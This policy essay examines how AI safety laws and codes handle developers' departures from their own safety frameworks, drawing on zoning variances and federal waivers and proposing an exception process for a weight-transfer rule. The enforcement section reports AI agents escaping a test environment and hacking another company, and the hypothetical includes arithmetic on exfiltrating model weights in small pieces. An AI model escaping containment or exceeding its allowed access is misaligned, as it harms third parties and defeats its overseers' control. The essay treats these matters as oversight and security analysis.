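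Audits raise the expected cost of a violation by making discovery more likely. If an audit raised the chance of discovery from one in ten to nine in ten, the expected cost of a violation with a $1 million penalty would rise from $100,000 to $900,000. The effect could extend beyond Illinois, because a developer will probably use much the same framework everywhere, and a published finding could alert California's attorney general.

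The audits have two weaknesses as a record of departures. An auditor who has to judge only "substantial" compliance could pass a company without listing every requirement it missed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also explains that the audits check companies against their own standards, so a company can prepare for one by loosening its framework. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

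### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that providers can follow to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must demonstrate compliance another way.

Of these regimes, only the code's Safety and Security chapter expressly requires developers to record their departures from their own frameworks. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are failing to follow it. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits their models, each time they didn't follow it since the last assessment, and why. If more lapses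 seem likely, they must plan how to prevent them.

A developer that has missed the same deadline four times must use the same assessment to explain the misses and to consider whether the deadline is right. But the developer makes that judgement itself, and a candid list of lapses could help a regulator build a case against it. This gives developers some reason to record as little as they can.

When a signatory updates its framework, it must add a changelog explaining what it changed and why, and give the unredacted text within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the AI Act, which sends disclosures to regulators, with SB 53, which requires developers to publish them. Openly revising a framework is therefore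 less embarrassing for a developer in Europe than in California, though an expert will read the revision sooner.

The chapter's recitals also state that if a developer can demonstrate that a method is more efficient and at least as safe, other developers should consider adopting it. But the code has no procedure for turning one developer's success into a new rule for everyone.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. These fines are for breaches of the act, so departing from a framework does not automatically lead to a fine.

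| | In force in December 2026? | If a developer departs from its framework | If it changes its framework | Who receives information about departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Publishes the text and a justification within 30 days | Nobody routinely |
| New York | No, from January 2027 | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Rules similar to California's | The new office and the attorney general, if they investigate |
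| Illinois | No, framework and audit duties from January 2028 | An auditor judges substantial compliance every year | Rules similar to California's | The emergency management agency and the attorney general, through audits |
| EU code | Yes, for signatories | Records each instance and the reason | Sends the text and changelog to the AI Office within five business days | The AI Office, which can ask for records |

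### Enforcement against OpenAI

The first serious test of California's SB 53 showed how narrow its reporting requirement is. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most categories of critical safety incident in the law require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only if they materially increase catastrophic risk.

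With a threshold this high, developers need not report many of the smaller failures that could help regulators learn whether departures are dangerous.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway, and California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. In mid-November Bonta sued, alleging in California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also claimed public nuisance. A nuisance claim does not depend on the wording of a developer's framework, so a company cannot defeat it by showing that it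 promised little or revised its promises in time.

### What regulators could learn from framework disclosures

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law therefore leaves developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. On this view, a company's justification for changing its framework could help lawmakers write the next law, as well as being useful to the company's critics.

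According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. That decision largely determines whether anyone can learn from revisions. Suppose five developers each promise to evaluate a model every 90 days, and three of them later lengthen the interval because rushed tests gave unreliable results. A regulator could ask for those results, compare them and decide whether 90 days was too short. If all five had promised to evaluate models "regularly", they could have made the same change in practice without revising their frameworks.

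More detail also gives developers more requirements to get wrong. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a good reason to let developers revise detailed frameworks quickly, but it does not justify accepting vague ones.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general on whistleblower reports, both in anonymised and aggregated form. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of who and what it covers. In these reports, the agencies do not have to count framework revisions, compare the reasons for them or identify requirements that several companies have missed. Researchers could compile the published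 revisions, but they would still not see breaches that companies had not disclosed.

The whistleblower report comes closest to a count of departures, but it will be a poor measure of how often they happen, because one departure might prompt several reports and another none. Aggregation could also hide whether the reports concern the same requirement at different companies, which is the most useful fact.

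In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside AI auditors, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. One creates a voluntary system of approved verifiers, and the other creates a registry of auditors that begins in 2029.

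*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) proposes that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature agreed, a developer could no longer avoid a baseline requirement by editing its own framework. It would have to comply, break the law or ask the state for a waiver, so California would have to decide whether to grant waivers and by what criteria.

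### Waivers for federal agencies' AI

The US government already has a waiver system for its own use of AI. In April 2025, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, set minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems that agencies rely on for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing a system before use, assessing its likely impact, monitoring it and keeping human oversight.

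An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system through a written determination based on a risk assessment of that system. The officer must find that following the practice would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. Officers must track waivers centrally and report them to the budget office, and agencies must publish summaries.

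Repeated waivers of a practice on the safety ground would suggest that it needs revision, while repeated waivers on the operational ground, like hardship exemptions for small refineries, would show only that it is burdensome. A useful count would therefore separate waivers by ground and by practice.

The budget office is well placed to see when several agencies seek waivers of the same practice, and it can rewrite the memorandum. But the officer who grants each waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system. NASA had a similar arrangement when the manager of the shuttle's boosters waived his own launch constraint.

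### The SANDBOX Act

U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies and individuals apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers from federal regulations that affect their AI products or methods. These waivers would directly inform changes to the rules. Applicants would need a US business, or a plan to establish one within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement. The bill covers federal agencies' rules, so it would not excuse a developer from SB 53 or from its own framework.

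An applicant would have to identify each rule it wanted relief from, explain why, describe the foreseeable risks and show that the benefits outweighed them. The agency responsible for the rule would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency did not answer, the White House office would presume that it had no objection. An applicant who was denied could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency.

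A waiver would last two years, and the holder could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the holder had broken the terms and failed to correct the violation. Holders would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and submit reports on risks and benefits during each waiver. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue.

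Each year the director would send Congress a "special message" recommending rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The message would list how many times agencies had waived each rule, how many times they had refused, and why. Congress could then change the rules by a joint resolution under a fast procedure. According to Lawfare, this would need only majority votes and avoid the Senate filibuster.

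The SANDBOX Act would provide a more direct route from repeated exceptions to legislation than any zoning law discussed so far. Unlike Lexington's ordinance, it would make somebody responsible for proposing an amendment. Its record would also include refusals, harms, and the number of consumers affected, which is far more than most cities know about their variances.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents these reports as a way to inform later policy. The committee quotes Cruz as arguing that the bill would give entrepreneurs room to compete within "guardrails for safety and accountability". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House office, said sandboxes would prevent fragmented rulemaking from stifling the adoption of new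 products.

Critics object to how long the waivers could last and who would control them. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter opposing waivers of federal law for up to a decade (*Letter opposing S.2750*). Lawfare notes that the White House office could apply for waivers itself, appeal if an agency refused, and then rule on its own appeal. If it won, any company could apply to use the waiver. That would almost change the rule for everyone without the usual rulemaking, much as the Lexington board did when one shopping centre's owner applied on behalf of every shop.

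The bill also requires the special message to explain why each rule on both lists "should be amended or repealed", even if agencies have refused every request for relief from it. A refusal might show that a rule is still needed, but the bill does not provide for that conclusion. The director could recommend an amendment that makes a rule stricter, though the programme's stated purposes are to encourage AI development, jobs and economic opportunity.

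A count of waivers under this system would be hard to interpret because some would reflect an agency's careful finding and others only its failure to answer within 90 days. Even the careful findings would show only that benefits outweighed risks, which is a weaker test than equal safety. Congress could reduce these problems by requiring the message to list default approvals separately from reviewed ones and to give the evidence, other than a lack of accidents, for each recommended change.

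The bill was still in the Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*, and it will expire in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

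## How to structure the revision process

The SANDBOX Act would make one official responsible for proposing rule changes based on a record of waivers. Zoning reformers have paid less attention to that job than to improving the boards that grant variances.

David Owens reviewed the criticism of variances published between 1960 and 1990. According to Infranca, Owens sorted the proposed reforms into four groups: minimum procedural safeguards, better decision-makers, new standards for variances, and zoning codes that need fewer variances.

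### Better procedures and better boards

Owens's own survey with Brueggemann partly tests the proposals about procedures and decision-makers. North Carolina cities and counties reported 1,806 variance petitions over twelve months, and their boards granted 1,295 (72 per cent). Owens and Brueggemann compared boards with and without various safeguards.

| Feature of the board | Grant rate with it | Grant rate without it |
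|---|---|---|
| Members trained in the past year | 70% | 72% |
| Staff present a report at the hearing | 72% | 72% |
| The board's lawyer attends frequently or always | 72% | 71% |
| Members with more than three years' experience | 76% | 69% |

Training, staff reports and a lawyer's attendance made almost no difference to the grant rate, and experienced members granted more requests than newcomers. But a trained board could approve the same share of requests and choose more deserving ones, so the survey also included a question for zoning administrators about how often their boards followed the legal standards. Their answers did not vary appreciably with training, experience, staff reports or a lawyer's attendance.

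In cities of more than 10,000 people, all of which had staff reports, 45 per cent of administrators said their boards always or almost always followed the standards. In towns of fewer than 500 people, 78 per cent said so. These answers give little support to the hope that better-prepared boards will apply the law more faithfully, though they are opinions, and administrators in larger cities may have been more candid.

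Some reformers would make variances harder to approve. New York's 1916 ordinance required five votes out of seven, and Bassett explained that its drafters chose a supermajority because a variance departs from the law. But North Carolina's boards granted 72 per cent of petitions even though state law often required four-fifths of the members to agree. Infranca adds that a supermajority can let the policy preferences of a few members decide the outcome.

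### New standards and better codes

Denver replaced its hardship test with a list of justifying circumstances, and Massachusetts has loosened its test too. According to Nixon Peabody's *Massachusetts zoning changes ease residential variance standards* (2026), the state's boards may now consider "public housing benefits" when they review an application. They may also grant variances for residential uses where local zoning had prohibited such variances.

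A looser standard for granting variances changes what the record of them is evidence of. If a city grants a variance for its housing benefits, that is evidence that the city wants housing rather than that the lot was unusual.

The most direct reform is to change the code. A 2012 American Planning Association article argued that if a city has approved many variances to one provision, "it is irresponsible not to amend the code". The best evidence that this reduces requests comes from Philadelphia, where applications fell after the city overhauled its code. In the North Carolina survey, places that adopted zoning before 1960 granted 82 per cent of petitions, compared with 57 per cent in places that adopted it from 2000 onwards. This fits the same idea, since older codes may suit their cities less well, but older boards may instead have got into the habit of granting petitions.

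A city can also review its code on a schedule, without waiting for requests to accumulate. The City of Somerville's *5 Year Zoning Review* proposes dropping a requirement that certain residential buildings raise their ground floor slightly above ground level, on the grounds that the rule constrains design and makes buildings less accessible. Those reasons concern the rule's effects, so they would be just as good if nobody had ever applied for a variance.

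### What 25 cities publish

Infranca thinks all four kinds of reform have merit, but he considers transparency a more immediate reform that would also make the others easier. He surveyed the 25 largest American cities with zoning to see what they ask of applicants and what they publish about variances.

Most of the cities use application forms that address the legal test for a variance. Chicago, Philadelphia and Seattle, among others, list each criterion with space for the applicant to explain how the project meets it. Los Angeles makes applicants copy each required finding onto a separate page. Dallas only explains the criteria, and the forms in San Jose, El Paso and Boston offered no substantive guidance. Sacramento used such a form by 1931, and Reps predicted in 1955 that these forms would eliminate irrelevant lines of inquiry. Yet Infranca knows of no research on whether they improve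 decisions or change how many variances boards grant.

Few cities publish annual reports on requests for zoning relief. Dallas publishes the fullest one, which gives the staff's recommendation and the board's action in every case. It also makes recommendations to the city council, but it doesn't recommend specific zoning changes. New York's reports were very brief, but they listed the code provisions from which owners had sought relief, which is the information a legislature most needs. The city required these reports as part of a set of reforms in 2017, and the board published them for only a few years.

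Several cities map their zoning variances. Reps had suggested this because a cluster of variances might reveal a hardship that the whole area shared. Charlotte's map is perhaps the most informative, since each recent case links to a decision letter with findings of fact.

Cities vary most in how they explain their decisions. Portland explains in its written decisions whether the project meets each criterion. San Antonio's staff give reasons for their recommendations, but the board just notifies the applicant of the result. Columbus posts scanned applications without the decisions.

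Transparency takes staff time, may delay projects, and could weaken a city that wants to bargain privately with developers. Infranca suggests limiting the duty to large cities or those that grant many variances, and letting applicants submit draft decisions. Drafts would save time, but a busy board could sign the applicant's version of the facts.

A duty to give reasons is also hard to enforce. Infranca doubts that a law could easily rule out boilerplate, and courts review few variance decisions. He would rely instead on a combination of forms, publication and public pressure.

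### The Somerville comparison

The best evidence for that combination comes from Somerville, Massachusetts. Applicants there must state clearly how they satisfy each legal criterion. The city posts every decision online, and its *Reports and Decisions* page lists the applicant's narrative and the staff's memo alongside the decision, so readers can check whether the board engaged with either. These practices might explain why Infranca and Farr found more substance in Somerville's decisions than in those of its neighbours.

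Infranca treats this as only some reason to believe that publication helps, and he is right to be cautious. Somerville may have had more capable staff or more time for each case. A city that already cared about sound reasoning would also be more likely to adopt a demanding form and post its decisions. Because Somerville did both, we can't tell from the comparison whether the form or the posting mattered.

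Boston recently began posting its full decisions, so a researcher could compare decisions from before and after the change. That would avoid comparing two different cities, although the mayor's overhaul of the board's membership would complicate the result. A city could learn more by giving a new form to a random half of its applicants and having lawyers grade the decisions without knowing which form each applicant had used.

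### Recommendation 2017-7

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that studies how agencies work and advises them on procedure. In December 2017 it adopted Recommendation 2017-7, which contains nine pieces of advice on waivers and exemptions.

ACUS advises agencies to try to write regulations that do not routinely require waivers. An agency that has approved "a large number of similar waivers or exemptions" should consider revising the regulation, and if the problem lies in a statute, Congress should consider changing it. Revision may be better when an agency keeps granting waivers because a rule is outdated or ineffective. It takes more resources than another waiver, but it gives the public notice and a chance to comment.

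This advice covers only approvals, so it would leave out the many operators whom the FAA refused permission to fly at night, who probably had much the same difficulty as those it approved. A note to the recommendation partly fills the gap by citing earlier ACUS advice that poor compliance and public petitions can also help identify rules that need attention.

ACUS also advises agencies to consider letting applicants qualify by showing that they will achieve the same purpose as full compliance. Agencies should set public standards and procedures for waivers, and consider taking comments before adopting them and before approving particular waivers. They should announce how long each waiver lasts, or that it has no end date, and explain each decision in writing, publishing the explanation where privacy and other concerns allow. Representative examples can show future applicants what is likely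 to qualify.

Finally, agencies should treat similar applicants alike unless there are extenuating circumstances. This is fairer, and it also makes the record more useful. If similar cases get different answers, the number of waivers mostly reflects who reviewed them. But equal treatment can also make a board feel bound to repeat a bad grant, as the filling station signs in Lexington showed. An agency in that position should announce a corrected standard and apply it to everyone from then on.

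The recommendation is worded cautiously, mostly listing things agencies should "consider" doing or "endeavor" to do. It does not specify how many waivers should prompt a review, set a deadline for one or name who should conduct it. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017), the notice announcing the recommendation, confirms that it is not binding. In The Regulatory Review, Nielson and Nou, who worked on the recommendation, warn that agencies may be tempted to rely on waivers instead of amending outdated regulations. An agency that does this can still follow the recommendation, since it only has to consider a revision. ACUS based its advice on a research report and long discussion among officials, practitioners and scholars, so the advice is informed opinion rather than the result of a trial.

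### A process for an AI safety requirement

An AI developer could combine these ideas with lessons from aviation and spaceflight. The eight steps below are in the order the developer would take them. Some steps have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record the requirement's purpose | Argument, illustrated by Kingsport's front yards |
| Tie the request form to that purpose | Weak evidence from Somerville |
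| Keep a log that an outsider can check | Case evidence from Denver and Philadelphia, where counts showed which rules owners struggled with |
| Set a trigger for an inquiry | Argument, and ACUS's advice |
| Separate granting exceptions from revising rules | Case evidence from the two shuttle inquiries |
| Keep the old rule in force during the review | Argument |
| Require stronger evidence to loosen than to tighten | Argument from the stakes and the arithmetic of rare harms |
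| Make exceptions expire, and check the results | Case evidence from the shuttle's unreviewed waivers and the audit of drone waivers |

Suppose a company requires two people to approve any transfer of a model's weights between computers. It should begin by writing down the rule's purpose, which might be to prevent any single employee, or anyone who has stolen one employee's password, from copying a model whose theft could contribute to a catastrophe. The company should also record how much risk it is willing to accept and what it assumed when it chose two approvers. It should do this before anyone asks to deviate from the rule, because people who already want a particular answer will be tempted to choose a purpose that supports it.

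The request form should then ask how the team would achieve that purpose without the second approver, which model is involved, and when the team first knew it would need an exception. A separate box should ask how burdensome the rule is, so that the company can record the burden without treating it as proof of safety. The reviewer should answer the same questions in writing. Otherwise, as in San Antonio, the company will have careful applications but no explanation from the people who ruled on them.

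The log of deviation requests should include refusals and withdrawals as well as approvals, along with any conditions, the expiry date and what happened afterwards. It should also record how often teams followed the rule, which zoning files don't. Some entries would help a thief, for example by revealing where the company stores its model weights. So the company could publish only the totals for each requirement, and let an outside auditor read the full log and check a sample of entries against computer records.

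The trigger for investigating a requirement might be five requests about it from at least three teams within six months, whether or not reviewers approved them. One credible report that a requirement is dangerous or impossible to meet should also be enough. Any numerical threshold is a judgement, so the company should first test it on past records to avoid one like Kingsport's, which no requirement could reach.

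The trigger should only open an inquiry, which might end with a looser rule, a stricter rule, a better approval process or no change. If reaching the trigger number of requests created a presumption against the rule, teams could weaken any requirement by asking often enough. Requirements that attract no requests also need occasional scheduled reviews, because teams may be ignoring them.

The people who grant exceptions should not be able to revise the rule, and neither they nor the people who revise it should be responsible for the product schedule. A board of directors that approves policy changes, as Anthropic's does, could make the final decision on revisions if someone independent of the product teams prepares the case. The two groups still have to share what they know with each other, which did not happen with the waivers for the space shuttle's booster seals.

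The existing rule should stay in force during the inquiry. Otherwise, any group of teams able to trigger an inquiry could avoid the requirement for a few months. Teams could still apply for individual exceptions under the usual test. If the requirement itself turned out to be dangerous, the company should suspend it and put a temporary safeguard in its place.

The company should require less evidence to tighten a rule than to loosen one. If a new check proves unnecessary, the company loses some time and can remove it later, but it can't undo the theft of a model. A credible warning could therefore justify tightening a rule at once. Loosening one should require a test that would probably have exposed any problem, and approval by people who gain nothing from the change. Staff may find ways around a very burdensome rule, so a stricter rule should come with a date for checking whether people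 follow it.

Every exception should end on a fixed date or when something relevant changes, such as the arrival of a more capable model. Renewal should require new evidence, because people can easily renew a short waiver, as they did with the shuttle's launch constraint. The company should also measure whether a revised rule still achieves the purpose written down at the start.

### An example with 24 requests

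In a hypothetical six-month period, this company receives 24 requests to skip the second approval. Eighteen come from nine different teams and concern small test models. Four come from a single team shortly before a launch. The other two come from teams in unusual situations.

The company recorded 1,200 transfers in the same period, including 900 of small test models. Each approval takes 25 minutes on average, so the rule took 500 hours of staff time in six months, or 1,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, abolishing it would save $200,000 a year. If the theft of a full-size model would do $10 billion of harm, an added one-in-50,000 chance of such a theft each year would cancel the saving. No record of harmless transfers could show that the added chance was lower than that, so the company has no case for abolishing the rule altogether.

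The 18 requests about test models meet the trigger, so an inquiry opens. They come from many teams and concern models that seem to have little to do with the rule's purpose. The reviewers find that 16 of the models contain nothing that would help anyone cause a catastrophe. The other two are small but were trained on the outputs of the company's strongest model to imitate its abilities. Size alone is therefore the wrong test for an exemption, although every team had relied on it.

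The reviewers propose a narrower rule that would let one person move a model if it is below a set size and the company can confirm from its records that nobody trained it from a protected model. The reviewers also have to stop a thief from disguising a large model as many small ones. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the exemption covered files of up to 10 gigabytes, a thief could take the whole model in 200 pieces. With a limit of 20 gigabytes per person per day, the theft would take 100 days. The thief could cut that to 25 days by storing the parameters at a quarter of the precision. The company would therefore also need an alarm for anyone who kept reaching the daily limit.

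Before the board votes, security staff try to smuggle a dummy copy of a protected model out under the proposed exemption. If they succeed, the reviewers have to redesign the exemption. In the meantime, all nine teams still get two approvals. The company can shorten the wait for approvals without loosening that requirement by putting more approvers on duty.

The four requests before the launch need a different response. They all concern a full-size model, which is what the rule is meant to protect, and they arrived within eight days of one another. The stated reason each time was that no second approver was available, and none of the requests included another safeguard. The duty roster shows that approvers were at work on three of the four occasions. The exceptions officer refuses all four requests and asks inspectors to check the team's transfers for any weights moved without approval. The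 inspectors should not assume bad faith. On the fourth occasion no approver was on duty, and the company should correct that.

In one of the unusual cases, a government laboratory will admit only one company employee to the room where it tests models. The officer lets that employee load the model alone if two people approve the encrypted copy before it leaves the company and a laboratory official watches the loading. In the other, a court has ordered a forensic examiner to copy a disk without company staff present. The officer allows this if the copy is encrypted and the court holds the key. Each exception covers one transfer and keeps a second person involved by other means. If laboratory visits became regular, the company could write the conditions for them into the rule, as a city does with a special exception.

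No single decision would have suited all 24 requests. Granting them all would have let one person move a full-size model during a hurried launch, but refusing them all would have left hundreds of harmless transfers waiting for approval and obstructed a government test.

### Ways the process could fail

Logging could discourage the honest requests it is meant to collect. A team that expects trouble for asking may move the weights without asking, and the log will then make the rule look better accepted than it is. The company should never penalise a request made in good faith, and should treat an unapproved transfer much more seriously than a refused request. It should also compare the log with records the teams do not control. If requests fell from 24 to 8 while unapproved transfers rose from 2 to 15, logging would be leading teams to hide deviations instead of requesting them.

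That comparison works for transfers because computers record them. It works less well for a requirement such as testing a model thoroughly, because a team can do a hasty test and describe it as thorough. An auditor would have to repeat some of the tests or interview the staff, and would still miss some departures.

Being strict about exceptions can also stop useful work. Infranca worries about this effect if the hardship test is enforced in cities that allow little by right. The AI company should therefore adopt the narrower rule for test models before it becomes stricter about the remaining exceptions. Otherwise, the nine teams would be held back by a rule that everyone expected to change.

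Writing out reasons also causes delay. Denver's zoning board used to issue a one-page decision soon after each hearing, which let the owner start work while staff prepared the detailed findings. It then decided to issue the full written decision at its next meeting, which could delay a project by a few weeks, and began looking for a way to let owners start sooner. An AI company could choose between these approaches based on whether the action can be undone. A team that wants to postpone a routine report could get a quick answer and receive the reasons later, while one that wants to move protected weights should wait for the reasons.

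Teams that dislike a rule might coordinate their requests to reach the trigger for an inquiry. They would gain little, since the rule stays in force and the inquiry could make it stricter, but they could waste the reviewers' time. The reviewers should count copied requests as one and quickly close a repeated inquiry that contains no new evidence. Managers could keep the count below the trigger by telling staff not to file requests, or by recording one complaint under several headings. The auditor should be able to reclassify entries and open an inquiry without waiting for the trigger.

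The hardest problem is speed. A developer that releases models every few months cannot wait the four years or more that the FAA took to replace its ban on night flights. It can move faster than a federal agency and might limit each inquiry to 30 days. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the old rule should stay in force and the board should hear why they missed it.

Keeping the old rule is safer, but it leaves a bad requirement in place for longer, and impatient executives may rewrite the rule outside the process. A company that controls its own rules can always do that, but an auditor with access to the log could at least report it.

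Rapid progress also shortens the time that any loosened rule stays safe. A model small enough to be harmless this year may have a dangerous successor of the same size next year. The exemption for test models should therefore lapse if the company's small models become markedly more capable, even if the six months are not up.
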